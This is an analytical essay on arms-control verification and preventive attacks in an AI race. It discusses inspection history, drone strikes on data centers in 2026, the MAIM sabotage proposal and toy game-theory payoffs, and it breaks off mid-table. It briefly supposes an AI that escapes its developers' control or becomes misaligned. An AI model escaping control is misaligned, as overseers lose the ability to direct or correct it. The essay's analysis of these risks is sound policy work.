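A secret American paper of 1963 concluded that the Soviet Union mainly feared inspectors would find targets for a strike on its nuclear forces. American officials worried more about Soviet cheating. They could safely demand strict inspections because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and they sometimes proposed terms they would not have accepted themselves.

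Spy satellites made some agreements possible without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe credit missile silos for the limits agreed in 1972, after a freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. Coe and Vaynman emphasize that the United States could by then watch from orbit. The two explanations are compatible because satellites could count silos but not the missiles themselves, and the negotiators limited what satellites could count. Satellites don't fully explain why the earlier proposal failed, however, because the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it behind.

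The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best evidence that careful design can reduce the tradeoff. These missiles moved on trucks, often at night, so satellites alone were not enough to monitor them. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to them. The CIA suggested dropping on-site inspections altogether.

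The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25. The missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. It could identify a banned missile while revealing little else about a permitted one. The Soviet Union stayed wary, and later complained that the device had recorded images several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

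Soviet politics changed at the same time as the technology. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see the disorder of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think the generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. It is hard to say how much of the agreement was due to the X-ray device and how much to the leaders' decision that they had less to fear.

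The tradeoff remained even then. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger inspections for biological weapons in 1991, mainly to protect its own biological defense work. It did so even though it had discovered an enormous secret Soviet programme and did not know whether all of it had ended.

### Exchanging the locations of missiles

Besides allowing inspections, American and Soviet negotiators told each other where their missiles were. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker describes how this worked under the 1987 treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons. Each side listed the locations of the missiles and other delivery vehicles that each treaty covered, updated the list, and reported any it destroyed. Inspectors then visited the declared sites, mostly to count and measure things. Satellites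 and spies, not inspectors, searched for secret sites.

Baker and colleagues use this as a precedent for asking states to declare their AI data centers. They accept that an enemy could use such a declaration as a list of targets, but note that a similar risk did not stop the two superpowers. They add that states could reduce the danger by deterring attacks and shielding the sites. They also consider a list of data centers less sensitive than a declaration of how each one is used, which would include the models and algorithms.

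The precedent shows that enemies can exchange lists of targets for decades without attacking. It is weaker support for declaring AI data centers, for two reasons. The superpowers could disclose the locations of their silos partly because each also had submarines hidden at sea, and could still have retaliated after an attack on every listed site. A country that declares all its large data centers may have no hidden reserve of computing power, although its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. The treaties also covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. Neither expected that waiting would let the other pull decisively ahead, so neither had much to gain from a preventive attack.

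India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The lists include civilian sites, so this precedent avoids part of the first difficulty. They also specify which sites the promise covers. But each country chooses what to put on its list, and no inspectors check whether it is complete, so the exchange does little to detect a hidden programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of the fear of retaliation.

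### Counting attacks, and the cases that leave no trace

A few well-known cases cannot show how often monitoring leads to attack. In the most relevant statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two had already fought each other, if their foreign policies diverged sharply, or if the state with the programme was highly autocratic. None of these factors measures how much the attacker could see of the programme, so the study does not show whether openness makes an attack more or less likely.

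The number of strikes is also small. Fuhrmann's later work refers to more than ten, but several hit the same few countries, so they are not independent tests. Neither safeguards nor secrecy has always prevented a strike. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under international safeguards, and in 2007 it destroyed a reactor that Syria had tried to keep secret.

Comparing only the programmes that exist would be misleading, even with a much longer list of strikes, because it would leave out any state that openness deterred from starting a programme. The invented figures below show how large the error could be. They compare 40 states whose rivals can see them clearly with 40 whose rivals cannot, all of them tempted to build a weapon.

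| | Easily observed states | Hard-to-observe states |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted to build a weapon | 40 | 40 |
| Start a programme | 4 | 16 |
| Suffer a strike | 2 | 4 |
| Strikes as a share of programmes | 50% | 25% |
| Strikes as a share of tempted states | 5% | 10% |

Visibility halves the risk of a strike among all 80 states, but it would appear to double the risk to a researcher who studied only the 20 programmes.

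South Korea and Taiwan both worked toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and both backed down after the United States found out and pressured them. A list of strikes on weapons programmes would therefore omit both cases. They are imperfect examples of how rivals behave, because the United States was their protector and could threaten to withdraw its support instead of using force.

A second selection effect makes inspections look safer than they are. States with the most to lose from inspectors are the most likely to refuse them, as Saddam did at his palaces and Britain did between the wars. So most inspections that take place are ones the inspected state thought it could survive. A peaceful record among them is weak evidence of what would happen if a frightened state had to open its most sensitive sites.

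The two errors have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either. To measure them, a researcher would need to know which states considered a weapons programme but never began one, and what their rivals could have seen if they had begun one. Governments rarely keep records of the weapons they decided not to build, and they have little reason to publish the records they do keep.

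## Whether a rival would gain from striking an AI programme

A rival that learns of a buildout, from inspectors or from spies, still has to decide whether an attack would leave it better off. In the worked game, the rival lost 60 if the feared power shift happened and 20 if it struck, but both figures were invented. For a real AI programme, writers disagree about how much a rival would lose from the power shift. Some expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to disarm every other, while others think a nuclear-armed state could fall far behind and still be safe from conquest. The loss from striking is slightly better known, because states at war attacked several data centers in 2026.

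### Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies the models above, doubts that AI will undo the main effects of nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that these weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which makes relative size matter much less. North Korea has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. It would be no easier to conquer if AI made the American economy many times larger.

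To escape this, a state would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or stop almost all of them from arriving. Destroying them first would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in a plan that nobody could test, and the enemy could add decoys. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's command system instead, but probably only for a while, and the enemy can protect the system by cutting it off from outside networks.

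Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense is even harder, partly because bombs can be delivered without missiles. A state could smuggle them into an enemy's cities in advance or send them into harbors on underwater drones. Russia has been working on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If it could do anything physics allows, no defense would work, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build it would make no sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what AI could not do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice until the order goes out.

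*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing view, whose adherents expect cyberattacks that could completely disable a country's ability to retaliate, and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

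The gorilla comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but not a reason to think that a deterrent would fail. It also applies to the state planning the attack. Its leaders would have to risk their cities on an AI's claim that it had found every submarine, which they could check no better than the gorillas could.

Fearon's argument is most convincing about a state's survival. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend, and that it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But a declining state also fears the peace terms it would have to accept once it is weaker, as he argued in 1995, so a rival could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose a great deal.

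Powell's condition suggests that such a loss would not justify an all-out nuclear war. If fighting destroys half or more of the benefits in dispute, no shift in power would make war worthwhile, not even one that raises the investing state's chance of winning from zero to certainty. The more realistic danger is a limited strike by leaders who expect it to stay limited.

### How long a lead would have to last

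Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, replies that a state would need a large lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems but not one that is slightly behind. Rendall and colleagues also note the argument that a lead might not last because competitors could steal the advances.

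Turning an advance in AI into military power also takes time. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, production methods and soldiers who know how to use it, and that people in large organizations disagree about thousands of small decisions. Suppose the leading state is six months ahead and needs two years to design, build and deploy a new weapon. Its competitor has equally good AI for the last 18 months of that period and can use it to prepare a defense. If AI and robots cut the two years to three months, the weapon arrives three months before the competitor catches up.

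This disagreement is partly about the speed of AI progress, and the evidence now counts against those who expected a slowdown. *Against racing to AGI* argues that diminishing returns to computing power and data make large leads doubtful, but grants that AI could offset them by finding better algorithms. McCandlish's account of Anthropic's models in 2026 is consistent with that possibility. Faster research could produce a larger lead in capability, but it does much less to speed up construction, military training or the testing of a disarming strike.

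### When fear leads to an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when a state might go to war over AGI. They took continued rapid progress as given and studied its political effects. Their framework has four variables, according to Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic:

- the kind of power shift that a state expects
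- how well different forms of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the other is inevitable, including excessive demands once the other is stronger

The first three variables are explicit in the worked game, and the fourth is implicit in the figure of 60. If a rival would lose 100 to a hostile investing state and nothing to a friendly one, an expected loss of 60 means it believes the state is 60% likely to be hostile. If it put that chance below 20%, its expected loss would be less than what it would lose by striking, so it would tolerate the same buildout.

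Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios of how preventive pressures could lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks, which can fall short of war. Sabotage or a single strike may be more likely than a war.

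In the monopoly case, a state that already has AGI watches another state invest to catch up. Bas and Coe's model describes the same situation. The leader might be more tempted to attack than a state without AGI, because it has seen what the technology can do and doesn't have to rely on a forecast. It may also be able to use AGI to plan the attack and defend itself against retaliation. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to keep its nuclear monopoly.

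A laggard also has alternatives to fighting. Mueller suggests in the RAND collection that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private American company.

### What leaders believe, and how monitoring changes it

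Leaders will have to make these judgments before anyone knows whether AI would give a state a decisive advantage. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's finding that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. If leaders expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they will think they have time to catch up and will have less reason to attack. A government that disbelieves Fearon's argument about submarines might still attack, even if he is right.

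According to Clark, advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become help leaders prepare for it, but may also persuade them that they cannot let another country have it first. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find a similar problem in the case for an American race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, the United States has a reason to build it, but other states also have a reason to fight to prevent that.

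Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it was confident that the other was holding back too. Verification can supply that confidence. It is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and so would still want to race after verifying the other's restraint.

Governments may also start from different beliefs about the same technology. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI development closely and competently, partly through spies, and so to judge the danger fairly accurately. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics prevail, Chinese officials could see an enormous American buildout without much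 alarm. The same buildout might frighten them a year later if a new result changed their minds.

How monitoring affects fear therefore depends on what the observer thinks makes an AI programme dangerous. The small size of Huawei's Horinger campus compared with Colossus 2 would reassure an American official who thinks the largest computers will win, but not one who thinks good algorithms could make a campus of that size dangerous.

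The scale of a buildout can suggest that AI is decisive. A government that doubts this may see tens of billions of dollars going into each site and wonder what the investing state knows. The spending is weak evidence where private companies are investing in the hope of profit. It is stronger evidence where a government is paying for computers with no obvious customers, and it would be stronger still if inspectors confirmed that there were none.

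### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reviews Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centers in March 2026, early in the Iran war. The drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and services that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

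In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. The data centers housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Days later, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was still building.

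None of these attacks was meant to keep a rival from leading in AI. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers, and Martin expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia is years behind the United States and China. Iran was trying to put pressure on its enemies in a war already under way. The attacks are evidence of how vulnerable data centers are, but much weaker evidence of whether a state at peace would start a war over one.

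A state at war has already lost most of what it would lose by attacking. Ukraine could hit Yandex without losing a peace, a trading relationship or a promise of restraint, because it had none of these with Russia. A Chinese strike on Colossus 2, or an American strike on Horinger, would put all three at risk. Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine from attacking data centers, so such weapons do not protect every valuable building in a long war. They might still deter an attack that would start a new war.

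The attacks may also have discouraged investment. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a campus originally planned at ten square miles, and the plan is now reportedly under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports that insurance in the region costs more. This resembles deterrence in Debs and Monteiro's model, except that the companies can build in a safer country instead, which does little for a rival that fears the AI itself.

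### What a strike would leave intact

The Amazon customers who lost everything had kept their data in one place. An AI developer has good reason to store copies in several. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once training ends, an attacker would have to destroy every copy, including any on a disconnected drive in a safe. The algorithms and the people who wrote them would also survive the loss of the building.

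Destroying the chips after training would still force the owner to run fewer copies of the model and develop its successor more slowly, which is a serious loss if AI is doing much of the research. But this would only delay the programme, whereas a strike that interrupted the training run might prevent the feared model from existing for some time. A rival considering an attack therefore has a reason to strike before training ends, which makes early warning more valuable to it.

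Spreading the programme over several sites reduces the value of a strike further. Suppose a state has five equal data centers, any one of which could continue the work, and an attack on each has an independent 80% chance of destroying it. The chance of destroying all five is about 32.8%, which is less than the 80% for a single site and just below the one-third success rate that made a strike worthwhile in the worked game.

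The surviving sites must still have enough computing power, however. A training run that would have taken five months on all five sites would take 25 months on one, and that much delay may be enough for the rival. Dispersal therefore protects a programme best when the result the rival fears needs only a fraction of the state's computing power. Better algorithms make this more common, so although they make secret training easier, they also reduce what an attacker can achieve by destroying the largest campus.

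If the route to AGI depends on very large data centers, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening them and building in redundancy, so that development does not rely on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize this kind of resilience, along with defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, over winning the race or slowing it down. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it arrives.

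Mueller's chapter explains why resilience is difficult. A state has to spend money and accept slower AI development in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks. It also has to protect the whole programme, because an enemy can choose the weakest point. Five data centers that depend on one power station, or on replacement chips from one factory, are less independent than they look. Researchers are also potential targets, and fortifying a data center doesn't protect them on their way home.

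Making an attack unlikely to succeed may not deter a rival that has little to lose by trying. A missile attack that probably won't work is a poor choice because it could start a war. But a rival might have so little to lose from an anonymous cyberattack with the same chance of success that it tries repeatedly. The defender can threaten to retaliate only if it can identify the attacker.

### The risk of nuclear war

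The states with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so even a small risk of escalation can outweigh the gains from a strike. In the worked game, a rival that strikes successfully ends up 40 better off. If nuclear war would leave it 6,000 worse off, a risk of more than about one in 150 that the strike leads to nuclear war is enough to deter it.

That calculation assumes the feared loss is modest. If the rival instead sees a 10% chance that the buildout will lead to its destruction, which it considers as bad as nuclear war, the expected loss from waiting is 600. The rival would then accept a nearly one in ten risk of nuclear war to prevent the buildout. The weapons and the data center are the same in both cases. The only difference is that the rival has adopted, with some doubt, Aschenbrenner's view of AI instead of Fearon's.

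Fearon compares a severe crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. A rival that thinks its survival is at stake would bid high. The investing state might care less about one campus, especially if it had copies of the model elsewhere. But it would also be defending its territory and reputation, so each side could reasonably expect the other to give way first.

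On this reasoning, evidence that nuclear deterrence will survive AI makes an attack less attractive because it reduces what the rival expects to lose by waiting and confirms that the investing state will still be able to retaliate. Monitoring data centers supplies almost none of this evidence, since the number of chips at a site does not show whether AI can find submarines. A government that wants to reassure a frightened rival might do better to help it feel secure about its own nuclear forces than to give it a more exact count of computers. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's warning that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they fear destruction and believe they can prevent it without a general war.

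### Preparing to intervene

American analysts have begun to plan for this decision. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes doubts that building it would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find uses that are worth their cost. He also writes that China is pursuing a mixture of aims, and that AGI is becoming more important among them but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

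Among other things, the report urges the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. It also recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out what might lead the United States to act against a Chinese AGI programme, and how. Alongside these measures, it calls for diplomacy, including talks with China that cover AGI. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

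News coverage concentrated on military strikes. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026) reported that Stokes, speaking on 3 September, a week after publication, called on the United States to prepare for extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and strikes on Chinese data centers. Wilkins (2026) put strikes in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The recommendation to hold an exercise is more limited. It does not specify what an intervention would involve, and officials who took part might conclude that no strike was worth the risk. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report's description of strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

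If rehearsing an attack cuts the time a government needs to prepare one to less than the warning it expects, it can wait for evidence from tracking, and may never find any that justifies an attack. But a Chinese official deciding whether to admit inspectors would know that the United States was asking to count China's chips while practicing how to stop China from using them. Even if the exercise persuaded every American who took part that a strike would be a mistake, the Chinese official could not know that.

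## Threats of sabotage that depend on openness

Coe and Vaynman treat what an attacker can learn from inspections as a drawback of monitoring. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) think such information could help keep the peace. They propose a regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers would threaten to sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance of AI and would avoid fortifying their own programmes so heavily that the threat stopped working.

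### Why a rival might wait if it can still attack

MAIM assumes that rivals have reason to fear superintelligence whether or not the state building it can control it. A state that kept control could dominate all others, while an AI that escaped control could endanger everyone, including that state's allies. The argument also requires that other states can see a bid for dominance coming and sabotage it, and that the state making the bid knows this and therefore holds back.

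A rival that can still attack later has less reason to attack now. In the worked game, a rival that sees a 50% chance of the feared power shift strikes on suspicion unless it can count on early warning. The warning helps only if the data center remains vulnerable to attack. If the owner is about to fortify the site so well that no later strike would work, the rival does better to strike immediately. A rival that sees a 25% chance would tolerate the fortification, though it would be worse off.

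Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses and so stayed exposed to each other's retaliation.

Under MAIM, inspections would help protect innocent sites, so a state that fears sabotage has reason to show its rivals that a data center serves only ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of this checking without revealing confidential information. This could help a great deal, since fewer false alarms led to far fewer strikes in the worked game.

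A state that expected to win the race would probably refuse to stay exposed to sabotage, because it would be giving up the gains from winning. Two evenly matched states might agree to stay exposed. If both invest and the power shifts cancel out, each has spent 10 and gained nothing, so both would be better off if the threat of sabotage deterred them from investing.

### Seeing a bid for dominance and agreeing that it is one

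Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state would struggle to know when its rival's AI had reached the critical point. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their warning that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

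Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve visibility. They also propose a red line, "intelligence recursion", which a state crosses when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own instead of helping people do it.

It may be hard to tell when a state has crossed that line. In a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney points out that a state could add computers and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the work coding agents already do in AI development is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

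States may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that better monitoring would let states enforce earlier limits with more margin. Delaney agrees that China would probably notice a takeoff that lasted months or years, but adds that an unexpected leap in algorithms could catch it unprepared.

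Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold. But both countries would notice a failed power grid, whereas satellites cannot see AI gradually taking over research from people inside a company.

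Delaney suggests that small early attacks might show where the red line is, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who attacked it. An anonymous attack may discourage a project by making it riskier, but it is a poor way to send a message because the victim may mistake it for an accident or for the start of something larger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a formal model to show why the speed of detection matters. Two firms agree to develop AI slowly, but one may secretly go at full speed until the other notices. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and detection takes a year, the cheating firm gains a lasting lead worth half a year of full-speed progress. The agreement fails however short the delay if the risk of disaster is low, and can survive any delay if the risk is high enough. In between, it can survive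 only if detection is quick enough. A firm in this model can punish cheating only by racing, which leaves the lead intact. A state that could destroy the lead through sabotage might be able to tolerate slower detection.

### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a state needs for the AI race. The drone attacks of 2026 support their claim about data centers.

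Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit that many, since delaying the leading project could be enough. But as algorithms improve, more sites become large enough to train an advanced model.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that covert sabotage may stop working first. They suggest that developers may use large numbers of AI systems to repair flaws in their software, while better physical security and AI surveillance make covert sabotage infeasible. A state that monitors its own sites this way could leave its rival with only missiles. They imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep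 its threat credible, the state considers a missile strike that could lead to nuclear war.

They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips, better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make large data centers unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can build a more verifiable system.

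*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this time limit formally. It links the growth of computing power to the time states have to respond to a breach, and that time to what it takes to deter one. But the model counts only the money and other resources spent on monitoring. It leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, so it cannot show whether states would accept the monitoring that deterrence requires.

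Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The comparison is discouraging, because threats did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the 2025 attacks stopped inspections at the sites that mattered most. States that rely on both openness and the threat of sabotage to keep the peace may likewise lose that openness the first time they carry out the threat.

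### Whether the investing state would hold back

MAIM can deter only a government that knows about the threat and believes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in a crisis one of them may not have been told. Hendrycks and Khoja think national security officials will understand the stakes. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it. Ideas about acceptable force can also change, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

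Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition. People who favor MAIM therefore have a reason to alarm China, and Delaney lists doing so among the policies that would follow from preferring MAIM to an American race. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives nearly the opposite advice, that a leading state should avoid overselling the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. Mueller's advice looks safer, because Burdette and Demelash found that the beliefs MAIM relies on are also the ones that make a preventive attack most likely.

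A state might go ahead with its programme even if it believed the threat. Rehman and colleagues argue that giving up a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it has little to lose by trying. In the worked game, sabotage that does no harm beyond stopping the programme deters investment only if it stops at least 90% of attempts. A rival that detected 95% of attempts and successfully sabotaged 95% of those would stop just over 90%.

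Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend heavily on defenses. If this spending raised the cost of investing from 10 to 30, stopping 70% of attempts would be enough to deter investment. But the defenses would also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

They add that if a state hardens its program and refuses to negotiate, others will have ample proof of its belligerence. This inference is dangerous, because a state may harden its data centers out of fear of the sabotage that others have threatened. American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq's obstruction of inspectors.

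Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow American AI development. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees about a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise it depends on is likely. Delaney also notes that if the United States expected to back down, its best strategy might be not to race visibly. MAIM could therefore encourage secrecy, which it is meant to prevent.

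*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can emerge only when the model includes growing dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI.

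Root's result exposes a gap in MAIM. The threat to sabotage bids for dominance must come with a believable promise to leave other AI projects alone. If sabotage is easy to carry out and hard to trace, a rival may be tempted to use it against any successful competitor. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to refrain from seeking dominance.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could escape retaliation, so neither could gain from a large first strike. Under MAIM, states would threaten to strike first as a matter of policy.

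*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the enemy. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 when π is 90%, and 1,020 when π is 50%. The paper finds no equivalent restraint in a race to AGI. It assumes that the first state to control AGI would dominate the others, which could then no longer retaliate, and that misaligned AGI would ruin everyone, including states that had held back.

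Hendrycks and Khoja say such comparisons miss the point, because MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds and does not depend on retaliation. But this also makes MAIM more prone to error, because a state has to sabotage a superintelligence project while the evidence is still uncertain, whereas it can wait to retaliate until after an attack, when the facts are clearer.

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly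 across fields, so that no country suddenly gains complete dominance. If he is wrong, he hopes resilience would absorb some of the shock.

The promises would be hard to make credible. Patell and Guest explain that public promises work by leaving a government worse off if it later breaks them. To reassure a rival, that loss would have to exceed whatever an aggressive government could gain from a decisive strategic advantage, and a damaged reputation may look trivial by comparison. Still, Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence and not considering whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

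A promise not to attack is easier to rely on when the target is resilient, because an attack would probably fail anyway. Resilience does less to reassure a weaker state that fears what its rival will do with superintelligence.

Mazarr's plan also has conflicting aims on openness. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, but he also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of its own to make them more resilient. If China did the same, each country would be hiding what the other most wanted to see.

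### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme into three strategies. A state can protect the programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure and reward its rival so that peace looks better than an attack.

Unlike threats and rewards, protection doesn't depend on how the rival behaves. Threats of punishment must also be severe enough to deter, and threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not be. A state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI in exchange for damaging its rival's, which Mueller likens to trading a rook for a queen.

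Reassurance could include sharing technology, being more open about research or, as in the MAIM proposal, leaving data centers vulnerable. Mueller notes that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to stop the owner from misbehaving. The United States would struggle to arrange this, because its AI industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Neither superpower wanted to be vulnerable to nuclear attack, but both remained so, mainly because missile defense is so hard.

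A state can combine the three strategies, but it cannot make its programme as safe as possible from attack while leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival.

### Whether to harden and hide a data center

Suppose an investing state must decide how to build a data center that could run the training its rival fears. Hiding the data center makes the programme harder to detect, and hardening it makes an attack less likely to succeed. The table applies the worked game to five designs. A strike still lowers the rival's payoff by 20 and the investing state's by 50, even if the programme survives.

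| Design | Detection probability | Chance that a strike works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
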